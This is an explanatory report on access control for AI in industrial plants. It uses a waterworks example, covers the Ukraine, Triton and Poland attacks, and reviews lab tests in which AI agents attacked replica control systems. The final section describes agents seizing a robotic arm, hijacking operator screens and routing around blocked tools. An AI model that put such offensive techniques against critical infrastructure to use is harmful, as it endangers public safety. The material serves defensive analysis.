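# Control Layers and Access Policy for AI in Industrial Systems

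## How an industrial plant decides which component is in charge

Operational technology (OT) means programmable systems that monitor or change physical processes. They open valves in water works, run turbines in power stations and move car bodies along assembly lines. A fault in ordinary information technology (IT), the computers that handle records and messages, mostly causes lost data or delays, but a wrong number in OT can burst a pipe. OT equipment also stays in service much longer. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts its typical lifetime at 10 to 15 years and sometimes more, against three to five for office computers. Much of this equipment was designed when plants had no outside connections, and its designers saw little reason for a machine to check who was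 sending it commands.

In an industrial plant, some components command others. When engineers add AI, someone has to decide whether its commands take effect and what it may read, change or reprogram. A small waterworks has enough parts to illustrate these decisions.

### A small water works

For example, a town's water treatment plant might pass water through a tank where a dosing pump adds chlorine to kill germs and a sensor measures the chlorine concentration. A programmable logic controller (PLC) connects the sensor to the pump. A PLC is a rugged computer that reads its sensors, runs a short program called the control logic, and drives its equipment, repeating these steps in a fixed cycle. Here, the control logic is designed to keep the chlorine concentration at a target value, called the setpoint, of 1.0 milligram per litre.

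In the control room, the operator works at a screen of the supervisory system, the software used to watch and command many controllers. A supervisory system that covers scattered sites is called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). An engineer writes control logic on a separate computer, the engineering workstation, and loads it into the PLC from there. A data archive, called a "historian", stores the measurements. An account directory, often Microsoft's Active Directory, lists the people and programs that may log in and the groups they belong to.

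The last component is the safety shutdown, which has its own sensor and controller. If the chlorine goes outside fixed limits, it stops the pump and closes the valve to the town. It has to do both, because stopping the pump alone would send out untreated water. The formal version is a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors and controllers that brings a process to a safe state when it crosses a set threshold. These systems typically protect chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites, and a real waterworks of this size might use something simpler. The shutdown needs to be independent so that it keeps working if the ordinary controls fail. Stouffer and colleagues note that some newer designs let the safety system and the ordinary controls communicate, which gives operators more information but reduces the separation.

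### One change of dose

In summer the water warms and chlorine breaks down faster, so the operator decides to raise the dose from 1.0 to 1.2. She logs in and types the number. The supervisory software looks up her account, finds that operators may change this value, and sends a message across the plant network that writes 1.2 into one memory location in the PLC. On its next cycle the PLC reads the sensor, which still shows 1.0, and works out a pump speed. In the simplest scheme the sum is:

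pump speed = normal speed + gain × (setpoint − measured chlorine)

With a normal speed of 40% and a gain of 50 percentage points per milligram, the gap of 0.2 adds 10 points and the pump runs at 50%. As the chlorine rises, the gap shrinks and the pump slows. This scheme on its own tends to settle a little short of the target, so real controllers usually add a term for accumulated error. The archive records the new setpoint and the rising concentration.

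Only the software behind the screen checked the operator's identity. The PLC accepted a correctly formed message. Most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, according to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other federal bodies. On such a network, any computer that can reach the PLC may be able to write either 1.2 or 12 into it.

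Several other people could have changed the dose. The engineer could load logic that multiplies every setpoint by ten before using it, and the screen would still show 1.2. Many PLCs have a key switch to prevent this, and Stouffer and colleagues advise leaving the key at "Run" except while someone is programming. The administrator of the account directory can add any account, including his own, to the engineers' group. A technician standing beside the pump can switch it to manual, after which the PLC's commands have no effect. Someone who makes the sensor read low will raise the dose without giving any command.

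### Four powers

Most of these routes come down to four powers.

| Power | In the water works | Usual holder | What misuse can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Seeing the chlorine level or searching the archive | Operators, analysts | Reveal how the plant works to someone planning harm |
| Changing a setpoint | Raising the dose from 1.0 to 1.2 | Operators | Cause a wrong dose, within any limits the logic enforces |
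| Changing control logic | Rewriting the PLC's program | Engineers | Remove those limits, or make the display false |
| Changing who holds the other three | Editing groups in the account directory | Administrators | Give any account any of the powers above |

Stouffer and colleagues describe access as viewing, using or altering data and device functions, which covers roughly the first three rows. The last row covers changes to permissions rather than to equipment. Someone who has one of these powers usually also has the ones above it in the table. An engineer who can rewrite the logic does not need permission to change a setpoint, and an administrator can give himself an engineer's permissions. But the directory does not control the PLC's key or the pump's manual switch, so an administrator cannot turn them by editing an account. And where a PLC accepts commands from anyone, anyone connected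 to the network can change setpoints, whatever the directory contains.

In this report, the control layer is the set of functions that decide which component's commands take effect and what access each component has. At the water works, it includes the account directory, the network's firewall rules, the PLC's key and the pump's manual switch. Running the pump is not part of the control layer, even though the PLC that does it is a controller. A management system configures or administers other systems, as the engineering workstation and the account directory do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, or NCSC (2026), sets out a rule for management systems called "browse down", which says that an organisation should trust the device it administers from at least as much as the system it administers. An engineer who programs the PLC from a laptop that is also used for email breaks this rule.

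Many sources use "control plane" and "management plane" for similar things. In computer networking, *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) separates the control plane from the plane that forwards data. For office systems, Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* bases the control plane on central identity systems and uses "management plane" for the work of running applications and their underlying infrastructure. Microsoft's *implement privileged access* places privileged accounts in the control plane because their holders can modify identities and change security settings, which is the fourth power. Authors draw the boundaries differently, so it helps to check which functions each one means.

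Many engineers and security agencies therefore argue that when a plant adds AI, its owners should first settle and protect the control layer and the management systems, because whoever controls those can usually gain control of the rest. Others would start by identifying what is on the network, or by preserving the ability to run the plant by hand. The attacks, experiments and guidance in the following sections bear on whether the first view is right and what it implies for the access an AI system should have.

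### Identity and permission

Authentication verifies the identity of a person, program or device. Authorisation is an identity's permission to use something. The operator's password authenticated her, and her membership of the operators' group authorised the new setpoint. A plant can get one right and the other wrong. If everyone in the control room shares a password, the software still enforces the operators' permissions correctly, but nobody can tell afterwards who raised the dose.

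An access policy is the set of rules for which identity may do what to which component, and under what conditions. Administrators usually write these rules by role, because people change jobs more often than the duties of a job change. They define the "operator" role once, then add and remove people as needed. Rules can also be much more specific. CISA's zero trust guide describes separate permissions to read and write individual data points inside a PLC, so one account could write the chlorine setpoint but only read everything else.

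Fine-grained access rules make it practical to apply least privilege, the principle that each user or component gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. A maintenance contractor, for example, might get access to the PLC for one afternoon. NCSC applies the principle to connections between machines as well as to people. This matters for AI because an AI system will normally reach the plant through an account meant for software. NCSC also wants duties divided so that monitoring, analytics and business systems have no direct control over equipment.

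None of this catches an honest mistake. Stouffer and colleagues give the example of an operator who types 100 instead of 10 as a setpoint. She is who she claims to be and is allowed to change the value. A limit in the control logic stops the error, such as a rule that the PLC ignores any chlorine setpoint above 2.0. That limit is only as reliable as the restrictions on who can rewrite the logic.

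Strict checks also create a risk that office workers rarely face, because an operator needs the screen at once in an emergency and the seconds spent on a password can make things worse. CISA treats emergency access as non-negotiable and suggests "break-glass" accounts, which someone can use in a crisis for a short time and under close audit. Where logging in is impractical, Stouffer and colleagues accept physical substitutes such as a keycard on the control room door. That is reasonable for people but works badly for software, because a program running on a computer that stays logged in may be able to do everything the operator can without passing the keycard check.

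### Safety and security

Safety and security sound alike, but they are separate fields with different specialists. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries published that December, safety means preventing equipment from harming people or property. Security means protecting information and information systems so that they remain confidential, correct and available. A chlorine leak from a corroded pipe is only a safety failure, while the theft of a copy of the archive is only a security failure. If an intruder raises the chlorine dose, the security failure causes a safety failure.

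Stouffer and colleagues put safety above everything else in operational technology (OT), writing that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." A firewall that delays a shutdown signal would be one such measure.

The safety shutdown covers part of the gap between the two fields because it trips whether a broken valve or an intruder caused the overdose. But engineers choose its limits with accidents in mind, and an intruder who knows a limit can stay just below it. If the shutdown trips at 4.0 milligrams per litre, for example, the intruder can hold the dose at 3.9. And if the same engineering workstation can program both the PLC and the shutdown, anyone who controls that workstation can remove the limit altogether.

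### The Purdue levels and where AI sits

Engineers commonly sort a plant's systems into numbered levels, after a scheme known as the Purdue model. Level 0 touches the physical process and levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. CISA and its partners use the scheme to list established and potential uses of AI, and the water works fits into it like this:

| Level | At the water works | AI uses in the joint guidance |
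|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump | A source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLC | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator's screen | Models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archive | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
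| 4 and 5: business networks | Billing, planning, email | Language models and agents for office workflows; analysis of plant data alongside IT data |

Plants place the engineering workstation at different levels, usually 2 or 3. The safety shutdown system has equipment at levels 0 and 1 but should have its own wiring.

The agencies place predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3. They place large language models, which take in and produce ordinary text, mostly at levels 4 and 5, where the models may work on data exported from the plant. This describes typical use, and it may already be too simple. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026), by two engineers at a company that builds industrial control systems, reports that plant staff are trying out AI tools on their own, often with no rules about how those tools may interact with critical systems.

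Firewall rules also follow the levels. Stouffer and colleagues recommend allowing connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot send a message straight to the PLC at level 1. A data diode is stricter than a firewall because its hardware lets data travel in only one direction. With a diode between levels 2 and 3, the archive could receive every chlorine reading but would have no path back through the diode to the pump, leaving it only the power to read.

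A component's level describes where it sits in the network, which is a poor guide to its authority. Suppose the water works uses the same account directory as the company's head office. An administrator at level 4 can then give anyone an engineer's access at the plant, and the firewall will do little to stop that person if they log in through an approved route. CISA's zero trust guide calls for a separate OT directory for this reason. By contrast, a model at level 3 that can only read the archive cannot directly change the dose, even though it sits closer to the pump.

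### What a model, an assistant and an agent each need

A predictive model turns measurements into an estimate, such as the chance that the dosing pump will fail this month. For that, it only needs to read data. CISA and its partners describe a fictional example, a system meant to warn of failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The risk they list if it performs badly is that staff replace equipment too early. The same kind of model needs more authority when a controller acts on its output. If it estimates how much chlorine the town will need tomorrow and the PLC takes that estimate as its new target, the model is changing a setpoint, even if it is called "predictive".

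An operator's assistant answers questions and makes suggestions, usually with a language model. At the water works it might search the archive and the pump's manual, then suggest a dose of 1.2. It too needs only read access, though perhaps to more material, including engineering documents that an intruder would value. The operator keeps the power to act, but the assistant can still affect the dose by misleading her, because language models sometimes produce false statements that sound right. If she accepts every suggestion without checking the sensor, her approval is a formality, which the account directory will not show.

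An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools. If its task is to manage the dose, it needs permission to change a setpoint, and under least privilege it could change only that setpoint, within a fixed range. If its task is to improve the controller, it needs permission to change control logic. Krans and Idzikowski expect agents to reach that level of control slowly. They report that in most industrial deployments, the agent still only monitors and recommends, and an operator decides. They expect agents to test new logic in simulation next, with engineers reviewing the results before the logic is used in the plant. They see agents that rewrite live control logic with no human involved as a longer-term prospect. Even then, they expect people to supervise agents in hazardous settings, since models that work in normal conditions can fail at physical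 extremes.

No task at the water works requires an agent to change who holds the other powers. An agent could still gain that ability by accident if someone in a hurry runs it under an administrator's account, or if its job is to assign work and credentials to other agents. A rule that limits it to one setpoint then gives very little protection, because the agent can change the rule.

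## Attacks that used a plant's own authority: Ukraine, a Saudi petrochemical plant and Poland

In three well-documented attacks, intruders did much of their damage through access the plants had set up for their staff. They opened circuit breakers from operators' screens, loaded a program into a safety controller and sent other controllers commands to stop. None of the attacks depended on AI, though a language model probably wrote part of one tool used in Poland. They matter for AI because they show what an intruder can do with each of the four powers, and a hijacked or mistaken AI system could hold the same powers.

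These three incidents do not show how often attackers use a plant's own authority. Investigators wrote about them because the intruders got a long way in. When an access rule blocks an intruder early, there is usually no outage and no public report, so nobody can compare those cases with these. The three incidents also do not show whether a plant should spend its next dollar on access limits, monitoring or manual controls. When an analyst says that some limit would have stopped an attack, that is a judgement made in hindsight, and the attackers might have tried something else.

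### Ukraine, December 2015

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, operators at electricity companies in Ukraine watched the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers, the switches that connect substations to the lines they feed. Three regional distribution companies, Kyivoblenergo, Prykarpattyaoblenergo and Chernivtsioblenergo, lost supply within about half an hour. *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2016) puts the loss at about 225,000 customers and more than 130 megawatts of demand, with outages of up to six hours.

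Accounts differ on the number of substations. Whitehead and colleagues counted more than 50, as did Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, counted at least 27 in their *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), but thought that figure was probably too low. Kyivoblenergo alone reported 30, so the higher count is more likely. SANS and E-ISAC rated the national impact as low because few of Ukraine's electricity customers lost power and the outage was short.

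The intruders had probably been inside the companies' office networks for more than six months. They had emailed infected documents to staff and then collected passwords. At Prykarpattyaoblenergo, they also compromised the account directory. They used genuine usernames and passwords to log in through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that lets a distant computer act as if it were inside the building. The VPN required only a password to log in. They then used ordinary remote-access tools to take over the operators' workstations.

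SANS and E-ISAC concluded that the intruders caused the outage by operating the control system directly. Early press coverage had blamed BlackEnergy and KillDisk, malware that investigators had found on the companies' computers, but SANS and E-ISAC found that neither program was capable of causing the outage. In their account, BlackEnergy helped the intruders get in and KillDisk slowed the recovery. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* is more cautious and leaves BlackEnergy's role open. It relies on interviews with staff by a US team that could not review the technical evidence itself. Members of the SANS team saw some of that evidence, which is a reason to give their conclusion more weight.

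So the outage itself needed only a permission that operators use every day. Opening a breaker differs slightly from changing a setpoint, but it belongs in the same row of the table because it is a routine command that the existing logic allows. The intruders also held administrator accounts, which made them hard to remove. At 4:10 pm, staff at one company disabled an administrator account on the control software, but the intruders continued with a second one. Whitehead and colleagues describe how the staff later shut down the whole supervisory system and finally the VPN, but by then the attack had run for about an hour. Sobczak and Behr (2016) reported in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* that the intruders had also changed passwords so that operators could not log back in.

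If the VPN had required a second login factor, such as a code from a physical token, the stolen passwords alone would not have been enough to get in. SANS and E-ISAC also recommend "area of responsibility" limits, which tie each operator or workstation to part of the grid. If one workstation can open only the eastern breakers and another only the western ones, an intruder who takes over one of them can black out only half the area.

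That second limit would probably have helped less than it first seems. The intruders had already compromised operator screens at at least 17 local dispatch centres, so they controlled many areas at once. At Kyivoblenergo, according to Idaho National Laboratory, they also sent commands from their own client program straight to the system that managed the grid. A limit that exists only in the operator's screen software would not have applied to those commands. SANS and E-ISAC expected intruders to do this and suggested that the system check that each command comes from an authorised machine.

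The companies restored power by sending technicians to the substations to operate the equipment by hand. The intruders had corrupted the converters that carried commands from the control room to the substations, so even an operator with a clean workstation could not have closed a breaker remotely. Nothing in the account system could therefore have ended the outage. The intruders had also scheduled backup power supplies to switch off and flooded call centres with automated calls. More than two months later, the companies were still running the substations manually. CISA advises plants to prepare for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process."

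### The Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017

In August 2017, a safety controller at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut the process down. The plant's usual support for the safety system did not recognise the cause, and the owner called in security specialists only after repeated failures. They found malware, now known as Triton or Trisis, written to reprogram Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) calls it the first publicly reported malware to target a safety instrumented system.

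The intruders had been on the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. They moved from the office network into the plant network and eventually to the engineering workstation that programs the safety controllers. According to Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?*, they went through the ordinary process control system, which the plant had partly integrated with the safety system. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) explains that the messages used to load new programs into the safety controllers needed no password, although owners could give a controller a list of permitted computers.

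Like many PLCs, a Triconex controller has a key switch, a barrier that does not depend on the network. To load a new program, an engineer has to walk up to the cabinet and turn the key to "program". Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports the industrial security company Dragos's finding that the key at the Saudi plant was in the "program" position during the attack.

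The attack relied on a software flaw as well as the key's position. In an early account, Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, the malware needed no flaw in the product, but CISA later found that it exploited one in certain versions of the controller's internal software. The key's position let the intruders load a program, and the flaw let that program alter the internal software. The controller would then accept the intruders' commands whatever the key's position. Turning the key to "run" would have protected the controller before the attack, but would not have removed the intruders afterwards.

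The plant shut down through a combination of luck and good design. Safety controllers constantly check themselves and are designed to fail in a predictable way. The Triconex has three main processors that run the same logic. During the attack, a check on the controller's code failed, and the controller went to its safe state, which stopped the plant. The intruders almost certainly did not intend this. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Mandiant, the security company that investigated, had concluded with "moderate confidence" that they stopped the plant by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage. In CISA's tests, repeated attempts to load the malicious program made at least one processor fault, which gives some support to the idea that the shutdown was a mistake. A more careful intruder might have left the plant running with no working shutdown, and nobody would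 have known until the process became dangerous.

The intruders gained the power to change control logic in the safety system, where it can do the most harm. Changing that logic would have removed the protection against an explosion, though it would not have caused one by itself. The intruders had already passed through the process control network, so they might also have been able to create the dangerous conditions.

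Inexpensive limits on the key switch and the engineering workstation would each have made this attack route much harder. The switch should have been set to "run" and its key locked away. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises plants to show operators an alarm whenever the switch is at "program", which would have alerted them to the lapse even if they had never heard of the malware. Nozomi Networks, a security vendor, advises owners not to connect a safety system's engineering workstation to any other network. The attackers kept working, and Miller, Brubaker and colleagues reported in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that they had found the group inside a different critical facility.

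### Why safety systems should be independent

The case for keeping the shutdown independent comes down to a product:

rate of accidents = rate at which the controls fail × chance that the shutdown also fails when they do

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the dosing control at the water works goes badly wrong once in ten years, and the shutdown fails one time in a hundred when needed. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous dose reaches the town about once in a thousand years.

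Now suppose one engineering workstation can program both. If intruders take it over, the second factor is close to one. If they do this and reprogram both systems once in fifty years, the town gets a dangerous dose about once in fifty years. The shutdown's excellent record against stuck valves barely changes that figure.

A single accidental fault can also make both systems fail. If the controller and the shutdown system share a sensor that sticks at a low reading, the controller adds too much chlorine and the shutdown never trips. This is why engineers wanted separate sensors, wiring and controllers long before anyone worried about hackers. Intruders make the problem worse because they look for whatever the two systems share.

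Separation has drawbacks. A plant may want safety data on the same screens as everything else, and maintaining one workstation is cheaper than maintaining two. But operators can see the shutdown's status if data flows out of the safety system, without any path for commands to flow back in. Jeffries and colleagues also recommend layers of protection that no network message can alter, such as pressure relief valves and barriers around hazardous material. Safety logic built from relays, which are electrically operated switches, carries less risk of cyberattack than a programmable controller.

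An AI component that can write to both the control system and the safety system has the same effect as the shared workstation. For example, the water works might have an agent manage the chlorine dose and, because the shutdown trips too often in summer, let it adjust the trip limit too. If the agent wrongly concluded that the sensor reads high, it could raise the dose to compensate and, for the same reason, raise the trip limit from 4.0 to 5.0 milligrams per litre. One mistake would then cause both safeguards to fail, without any intruder. An intruder who hijacked the agent would gain access to both systems in a single step, whereas the intruders at the Saudi plant spent more than a year getting from the office network to the safety controllers.

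No AI component should therefore be able to write to both the control system and the safety system. Most of the benefit of AI comes from running the process well, so it is sensible to deny it write access to the safety system. It may still need to read safety data. After the Ukrainian attack, CISA advised enforcing monitoring-only access with data diodes and warned against relying on read-only permissions in software, which an intruder with enough authority can change.

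Indirect routes need the same attention. An agent with no account on the safety controller can still reach it if the agent runs on the safety engineers' workstation or can add accounts to the directory that the workstation trusts. The key switch helps here because software cannot turn it. An agent could still draft new safety logic and ask an engineer to load it, so the engineer would need a way to check the logic without relying on the agent's explanation.

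A plant might reasonably let an AI system request a shutdown but not prevent one. A mistaken request would then interrupt production, or cut off a waterworks' supply for some hours. That is serious, but it is a different kind of harm from losing the protection a shutdown provides. The owners would have to decide how many false alarms they could accept.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms in Poland, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar sites, a manufacturer, and a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, a national computer emergency response team, described the attacks the following month in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, added a fourth target, a smaller heat and power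 plant.

The addition shows that a steam turbine stopped at the smaller plant. From the January report, it was reasonable to conclude that the energy sites had lost communications and data but that no generating equipment had stopped.

| Energy target | What the intruders controlled | What stopped or suffered damage | What kept running |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar sites | Site firewalls and remote-control equipment | Grid operators' communication with the sites, including remote control | Electricity generation |
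| Large heat and power plant | Administrator accounts in the account directory | Some stored data | Heat and electricity supply |
| Smaller heat and power plant, serving about 50,000 residents | Three PLCs and some network equipment | Steam turbine and process-water treatment, for a short time | Heat and electricity supply to customers |

Each wind and solar site had a device that served as both firewall and VPN gateway. It was reachable from the internet and accepted a password without a second factor. The intruders wiped these devices, so CERT Polska could not establish exactly how they got in. Some of the devices had previously had known flaws. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen account may have given access to several. Once the intruders had administrator rights on the firewall, the internal divisions of the site's network gave little protection,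 because the firewall's administrator controls who can cross them.

Behind the firewall, much of the equipment still had its factory-set password. The intruders logged in and corrupted or erased the software of the controllers that link each site to the grid operator. Those controllers relay commands and measurements, and the turbines and panels kept running without them. CERT Polska judged that the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation too, though losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

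Here the intruders used the power to change control logic to destroy equipment rather than to steer it. The same sites also provide something close to a controlled comparison. The intruders damaged operator computers that had the default administrator password. Where the installer had set a different password, they tried to guess it, failed, and left the computer undamaged. CERT Polska does not say how many computers were in each group, and the intruders may have had little time at each site. Even so, an access limit is rarely tested against the same intruders on similar machines. The different passwords protected those computers but not the sites' communications, because other devices at every site still had default passwords.

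**The large heat and power plant.** The intruders gained administrator rights over accounts. They entered through VPN accounts that had no second factor and passed through a jump host, the guarded computer meant to control remote access. The VPN gateway stored login details for some users, so the intruders needed no further credentials to get through the jump host. They copied the account directory's database, then used the directory's own method of distributing settings to send destructive software to computers across the company.

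Monitoring stopped most of the attack. The plant's security software watched decoy files, and when the destructive program began to alter them, the software halted it on more than 100 machines. A second attempt also failed. Every access limit had already failed by then, which is a difficulty for the view that access control must come first. But detection alone had not been enough either. The software had flagged a probable password theft months before, and intruders could still use administrator accounts in December, though CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was behind both episodes. Requiring a second factor on the VPN and storing no logins on the gateway would have made the December route much harder.

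The intruders reached the smaller heat and power plant through a wind farm. The regional grid operator ran a private mobile data network to communicate with scattered sites, and the network's settings allowed any device on it to contact any other. From a router at the wind farm, the intruders found a controller at the heat plant that was on the same network and still had its default password. CERT Polska believes this is the first real attack to use such a network as a way in. The intruders also tried twice to log in to the plant's main firewall and failed. The plant had secured its firewall reasonably well but may not have recognized the mobile network as another way in.

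The intruders studied the network for a week, then switched three PLCs to "stop" and locked them with a password so that the staff could not restart them or change their logic. The password gave the intruders control of the PLCs' access settings as well as their logic. The staff recovered by resetting the controllers to factory settings, which also erased their logs, and reloading backups of the control programs. As in Ukraine, people with physical access to the equipment could undo what the intruders had done remotely. At first the plant blamed a contractor who was doing maintenance, and it reported the event only for information. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it knew of the other attacks.

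A changed password on the controller with the modem would have mattered, as would a rule on the mobile network that kept customers' devices from reaching each other. CERT Polska now advises plants that cannot check how such a network is set up to trust it no more than the internet. It surveyed organisations with similar networks and found that the open configuration was common in Poland, so other plants were probably exposed in the same way.

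Investigators disagree about who was responsible, but the access weaknesses are the same in either case. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska linked the attacks to a group known as Static Tundra, which others connect to Russia's security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group.

The fourth victim, a manufacturer, had no connection to the energy companies, and CERT Polska thinks the intruders chose it opportunistically. They again gained administrator access to the account directory and used it to distribute a program that destroys files. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written one function in the program, because its style differed from the rest and its comments made no sense. The function overwrote only about two-thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but it ran more slowly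 than overwriting the whole file would have.

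## Laboratory tests of AI agents inside industrial networks

The intruders at the Saudi petrochemical plant probably spent some of their time learning equipment that few hackers ever see. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, reports that the expertise and effort that OT requires have often discouraged hackers, and that security specialists now see AI lowering that barrier. Several groups have tested this in laboratories, where an AI agent can attack real controllers without endangering anyone.

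### Booz Allen's replica factory

Booz Allen, a US consulting firm and government contractor, ran its test on an isolated network in Chantilly, Virginia. Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, describes a stand-in for a factory with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a supervisory system, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm, wired into the layered zones a working factory uses. The testers told the AI models the boundaries of the network's subdivisions but gave them no code, engineering documents or guidance on industrial equipment.

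The models met all eight objectives Booz Allen had set. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. The rules required the models to wait for a person's approval before anything physical happened. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that a model got from a perimeter compromise to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. That figure comes from a single run and excludes the time an intruder would need to breach the perimeter.

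The models achieved all eight objectives, but they may not have done so consistently, since Pogorelec does not say how many tries they had. Suppose a model succeeds at any given objective three times in ten. With ten independent tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Its chance of achieving all eight objectives, with ten tries at each, is about 80%. Pogorelec does not name the models either, so it is hard to judge how many attackers could get hold of one as good.

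The individual runs are better evidence of how models handle unfamiliar equipment than the score is. In one run, a model found a protective relay, a device that trips breakers when it senses an electrical fault, sending requests to another device that never replied. The model identified the relay as critical to safety and devised a way to impersonate the missing device. This might have let it take control under the right conditions, but the model had not yet shown that the plan worked. In the test of the supervisory system, a model altered the wrong version of the operators' display, saw that nothing had changed, then found the right version and took over the control room's screens.

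The same model found a gateway, a computer that passes messages between the supervisory system and the equipment. The gateway had open, already authenticated connections to fourteen devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. From the gateway, the model could have sent real commands to the controllers while showing the operators false readings.

The replica had firewalls, separate network zones and security software, which slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote motor start. But the models often switched methods or found another route. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done, but they needed less time. A single run combined work that used to take several specialists and days of effort.

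### Re-creating an attack on a water plant

In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used an AI agent to help defenders by having Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 emulate attacks on a cyber-physical model of a water treatment plant. Emulation means re-creating a particular attack, or an attacker's methods, to find what the defences miss. Defenders can then make a change and rerun the attack to see whether the change helped. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, PNNL estimated that the agent let it reconstruct an attack in three hours instead of weeks.

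PNNL gave its agent much more help than Booz Allen gave its models. The researchers built software around Claude with ready-made tools for acting on a network, and they told it in ordinary language which attack to reproduce. The three-hour result therefore shows how quickly an agent can carry out a task that experts have already defined. It is weaker evidence of how an agent would handle equipment it has to figure out for itself. Anthropic also does not describe a human team doing the same task for comparison.

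One of the ready-made tools, meant to bypass a Windows security feature, sometimes failed. In one run, Claude responded to the error report by using a different known technique. Bypassing the feature was part of its assignment, so it was not disobeying instructions, but the run suggests that taking one tool away from an agent achieves little if the agent can still run commands of its choice. By the time Anthropic described the work, Claude Sonnet 4 was no longer one of its leading models.

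### Where agents failed

"Cooling Tower" is a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. At first no model could finish it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos both got stuck on the ordinary IT steps that come before the control system. Neither model reached the control system, so the result doesn't show whether they could have attacked it successfully.

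Mythos later became the first frontier model to complete the attack, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, which covers the institute's update of 13 May 2026. It succeeded in about three of ten attempts. The IT steps have probably become easier for models since then. Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index (2026) tests models on office networks, with repeated runs to allow for chance. In the October edition, Claude Opus 5 gained full administrative control of the test network in every attempt. This is only indirect evidence about Cooling Tower because the two networks differ.

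Many models also do poorly at planning attacks. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test in which the cybersecurity company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan complete attacks. The models did not carry out the plans. Across 2,520 attempts, three models succeeded roughly 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos counted as frontier models succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time, and the best US open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) succeeded 5.2% of the time.

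Some of the low scores may come from refusals rather than a lack of skill. In Booz Allen's office-network test, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks when the firm had no specially authorised account. Frenos did not name its models, so outsiders cannot check whether refusals lowered their scores. Frenos's co-founder told reporters that the software guiding the models was fairly simple and that better software could have raised their scores.

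Forescout, another security company, tried a narrower task on real hardware. Its researchers used Claude to adapt an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, from one PLC made by WAGO to a different model. Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, reports that the work "bricked" the device, or left it unusable. That would be a failure for an intruder who wanted to control a plant quietly, but it might not matter to one who wanted to stop the plant. The intruders in Poland ruined controllers on purpose.

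### How far the results apply to a working plant

The UK institute's tests had no active defenders, no security monitoring and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. Booz Allen's replica flagged unusual activity, but Pogorelec doesn't mention any staff responding by cutting a connection or locking an account. The lack of a response matters most for the success rates, because a model that gets ten tries in a laboratory may get only one in a plant where someone investigates the first failure. However, many small utilities have nobody watching at night, and an executive at the security company Armadin told Sabin that agents can already explore a network without necessarily triggering alerts.

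Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* describes a laboratory that replicates the equipment and software found in industry. Real equipment makes a laboratory more convincing than a pure simulation, but a working plant still differs from a replica. It may have decades of undocumented changes, which would slow an agent down, or more forgotten default passwords, which would help it. Moving a robotic arm is also easier than causing specific damage in a chemical process, which requires understanding the reactions as well as the controllers.

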